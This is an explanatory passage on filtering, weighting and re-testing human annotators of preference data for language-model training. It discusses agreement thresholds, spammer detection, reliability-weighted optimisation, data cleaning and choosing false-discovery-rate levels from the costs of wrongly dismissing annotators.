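Coyne recommends separate processes for separate qualities. For example, the designers could decide the tone of a model's answers, while representatives of the public decide how it handles political controversy. The same annotator could then be a poor judge of the house style but a good representative of the public. Someone who always picks the left-hand response without reading fails in all three roles, so a confirmed position bias is a much better reason for removal than unusual opinions.

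### How developers have screened annotators

OpenAI's soft 75% agreement cut-off, described earlier, fits the first role. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the researchers also compared candidates' flagging of sensitive text with their own, so they were choosing people who would judge as they did.

Anthropic's approach that year was closer to the second role. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a review of the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more heavily filtered dataset. They later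 found that their agreement with the crowdworkers averaged only about 63%.

Neither project tested its choice by training one model with the filter and one without. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, offers a little evidence. Its annotators agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time, and leaving out those with poorer agreement "did not help". Taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement from 72% to 77%.

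Some newer projects focus on screening annotators before live annotation begins. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, candidates rated and ranked 100 samples with known answers, and only those whose agreement with experts met the project's thresholds went on to annotate. An agreement rate based on 100 samples has a standard error of four or five percentage points, so people close to a threshold pass or fail largely by luck.

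*Thomson* (2026) instead recommends that experts such as doctors and lawyers annotate independently, then discuss selected disagreements. This treats a disagreement as something to resolve, but the discussion could also pull a well-informed dissenter towards the majority.

### When filters remove the wrong people

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested filters on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified spammers. In one, 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 survey questions about their work, and 40 were spammers. The researchers ranked people by three common measures of reliability and removed the lowest-ranked first.

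On the survey, no measure classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On the safety ratings, two of the three measures did, but only while they removed fewer than about 10% of the annotators. The researchers recommend removing less than 5%. Beyond that, every measure moved the average ratings further from those of the genuine annotators because it removed people with minority opinions.

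Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else. Those who stood out gave unusually fixed answers, whereas many filters are built to catch random ones. Someone who always gives the most popular answer can agree with the crowd quite often, so an agreement filter will keep that person and remove a thoughtful dissenter. The position test catches one kind of fixed answer and doesn't penalise dissent.

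Two datasets are a narrow basis for a general 5% limit, and neither contains comparisons between pairs of responses. Some of the spammer labels may also be wrong. But the result is a good reason not to run BH on a measure of agreement and dismiss everyone it flags. A low FDR would mean that most of the flagged people really disagree with the crowd, and the company may need to know about that disagreement.

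### Weighting instead of removing

A company can also keep every annotator and give less weight to unreliable labels. Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), published by Huang and colleagues in July 2026, builds on the reliability scores and likely true preferences described earlier. It drops comparisons whose most likely answer is a tie and weights the rest by how strongly the annotators agree, counting reliable annotators more.

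Suppose annotators with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 prefer the left response, and one with 0.5 prefers the right. The left response has 75% of the total reliability. RGPO converts this share into a consistency score between 0 (an even split) and 1 (unanimity), here 0.19, and then into a training weight. With the scaling constant set to 1, the weight is 0.59, compared with 0.50 for an even split and 0.88 for a unanimous vote. The weight would be 0.54 if all three annotators were equally reliable, so the reliability scores change a comparison's weight only slightly.

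Adding RGPO to three training methods improved scores in 32 of 36 comparisons across two datasets, two language models and two public benchmarks. Fifteen of the improvements were significant, and the four declines were all about one point or less. The largest gains came with a training method that had done very badly on one of the datasets without RGPO.

Much of the benefit comes from cleaner labels. On MultiPref, RGPO treated 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary averaging. When the researchers kept this estimation step but removed the training weights, the model retained roughly half to two-thirds of the improvement. With the weights alone, it did about as well as with no correction, or slightly worse.

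The reliability scores themselves are poor grounds for dismissing anyone. MultiPref's 227 annotators had an average score of 0.65, and some scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that these low scores came mainly from people who had labelled few comparisons. An annotator who is right 65% of the time has about a one in ten chance of getting four or fewer right out of ten, but practically no chance of getting 40 or fewer right out of 100. A company should therefore pull the scores of annotators with few comparisons towards the average before using them. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify annotators, so its scores belonged to positions in the list of annotations rather than to people.

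Weighting can also silence dissenters, though less visibly. If the method assumes one true answer per comparison, people who regularly disagree with the majority get low reliability scores and count for less. *NUTMEG* (2025) addresses this by estimating each annotator's competence while letting the right answer differ between groups. The company must supply the groups or infer them from behaviour, and a dissenter who belongs to no recognised group gets no protection.

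For position bias, the company can instead correct the labels with a position term, as in the crowdsourced ranking study.

### Removing comparisons instead of people

If bad labels are scattered among many otherwise good annotators, it makes more sense to remove the labels than the annotators. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. They trained a model on each cleaned version and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

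The method with the highest average score on all four datasets removed every comparison whose recorded label conflicted with the majority vote of six existing reward models. Reversing the suspicious labels instead of removing them worked less well, and on three of the four datasets it gave a lower score than no cleaning.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspicious comparisons removed | Suspicious labels reversed |
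|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Yeh and Li found a reason for this when they inspected 50 of the suspicious comparisons from HelpSteer2. Many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Reversing the label doesn't fix such a comparison, and the annotator isn't to blame for the prompt, so a company that counts suspicious labels per person should check who received the worst prompts.

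For two methods that need a preset removal rate, Yeh and Li put the best rate at 20% to 30% of comparisons, although the rate with the highest average score ranged from 10% to 40% depending on the method and dataset. These rates are all at least double the limit that Fleisig and colleagues recommend, which is 5% of annotators. Both papers could be right if most bad labels come from annotators whose other work is worth keeping.

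The benchmark can't show how many good comparisons each method threw away, since nobody knows the correct labels. A vote among reward models may also remove sound minority judgments and preserve biases that the models share, such as favoring long answers.

### Choosing q from the costs

So far q has mostly been 0.10, but the right value depends on what happens to the people on the list. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, start from the ratio between two costs:

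ω = cost of flagging a sound annotator ÷ cost of missing a faulty one

Flagging an annotator is worthwhile only if the chance that they are sound is at most 1/(1 + ω), where ω is how many times worse a wrong dismissal is than a missed faulty annotator. If a wrong dismissal is nine times as bad, the company should flag only annotators with at most a 10% chance of being sound.

Names near the BH threshold are less certain than the list as a whole, so it would be a mistake to conclude that q should be 0.10. In some simulations by Soloff and colleagues, the last name on a BH list was a false discovery more than 30% of the time at q = 0.05.

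In the example of 300 annotators, BH at q = 0.10 flags 16 biased people and 1.6 sound ones. With ω = 9, the company gains 16 and loses 9 × 1.6, or about 14, for a net gain of about 2, which is hardly better than flagging nobody. At q = 0.04, BH flags between 10 and 11 biased people and about 0.4 sound ones, for a net gain of about 7.

The table gives the best q for several cost ratios in the same example, using a normal approximation.

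| ω | Flag only if the chance of being sound is at most | Best q | Biased annotators flagged, of 30 | Sound annotators flagged, of 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 90% | 0.55 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.19 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.09 | 15 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.04 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.005 | 3 | 0.01 |

The first row could describe a cheap re-test. If it costs $50 to re-test someone and finding a biased annotator is worth $500, a wrong flag loses $50 and a right one gains $450, so re-testing everyone on a list that is half wrong is sensible. The harms of dismissal include the person's lost income, the expense of recruiting a replacement and the loss of any viewpoint that disappears from the dataset. The harm from missing a biased annotator depends on the fault and on how many labels the person produces. A length bias usually does more harm than a position bias, so it justifies a lower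 ω.

These values of q also depend on how many annotators are biased and how strongly, which the company doesn't know. Soloff and colleagues offer a rule that avoids the problem. It chooses the k that makes

p(k) − ℓk/m

as small as possible, with p(0) = 0, and flags the k people with the smallest p-values. If results are independent, the chance that the last name on the list is sound is at most ℓ. So the company can set ℓ directly to 1/(1 + ω).

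With ω = 9 and the ten annotators from the first worked example, ℓ is 0.10. The expression equals −0.0092 for a list of one annotator, −0.011 for two, 0.003 for three and −0.002 for four, and it is positive for longer lists. The rule flags two annotators, whereas BH at q = 0.10 flagged four.

### Steps between a flag and a dismissal

The company can start with a mild response and require stronger evidence for each harsher one, so it doesn't have to use the same cost ratio for every response.

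The first step is to re-test the flagged annotators on new data. Suppose the company runs BH at q = 0.55 and flags about 26 biased and 26 sound annotators, as in the first row of the table. It then collects 400 new comparisons from each and runs BH on those comparisons alone at q = 0.01. This second list contains about 23 of the 30 biased annotators and includes a sound one in about one of every nine such checks. The single run at q = 0.10 flagged fewer biased annotators and more sound ones. For position bias, the new comparisons can come from the next two weeks of ordinary work.

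Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking for noise by repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough, but that only catches severe cases. With 20 repeats, someone who guesses throughout changes about ten answers. Someone who guesses on a fifth of comparisons changes about three, which is hard to distinguish from an attentive person who changes 5% of their answers, or one in 20.

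Next, someone should read a sample of the annotator's work and ask them to explain their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend such a review before excluding anyone. The time spent on each comparison is useful evidence, because someone who disagrees after two minutes of reading is probably not careless. If several flagged annotators give the same reason, the company should correct its instructions or gold answers and withdraw the flags.

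If the annotator has misunderstood the task, training may be enough. *Cicero* (2018), a study of a system in which crowdworkers argue about the right answer, found that filtering by gold questions alone was ineffective because it didn't teach people the rules. The study replaced the filter with a quiz that explained each concept and gave feedback on every answer, and dismissed people only if they still fell short after a limited number of retries.

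Until the cause is clear, the company can give the annotator's labels less weight or correct them for position bias. Both changes are easy to undo, unlike a dismissal.

It is reasonable to remove an annotator who fails again on new data after training, if the fault matters for their role. The company should decide separately what to do with the labels it already has. It may keep a removed annotator's early labels if the fault appeared later, or discard the old labels of an annotator who has since learned the task and stays.
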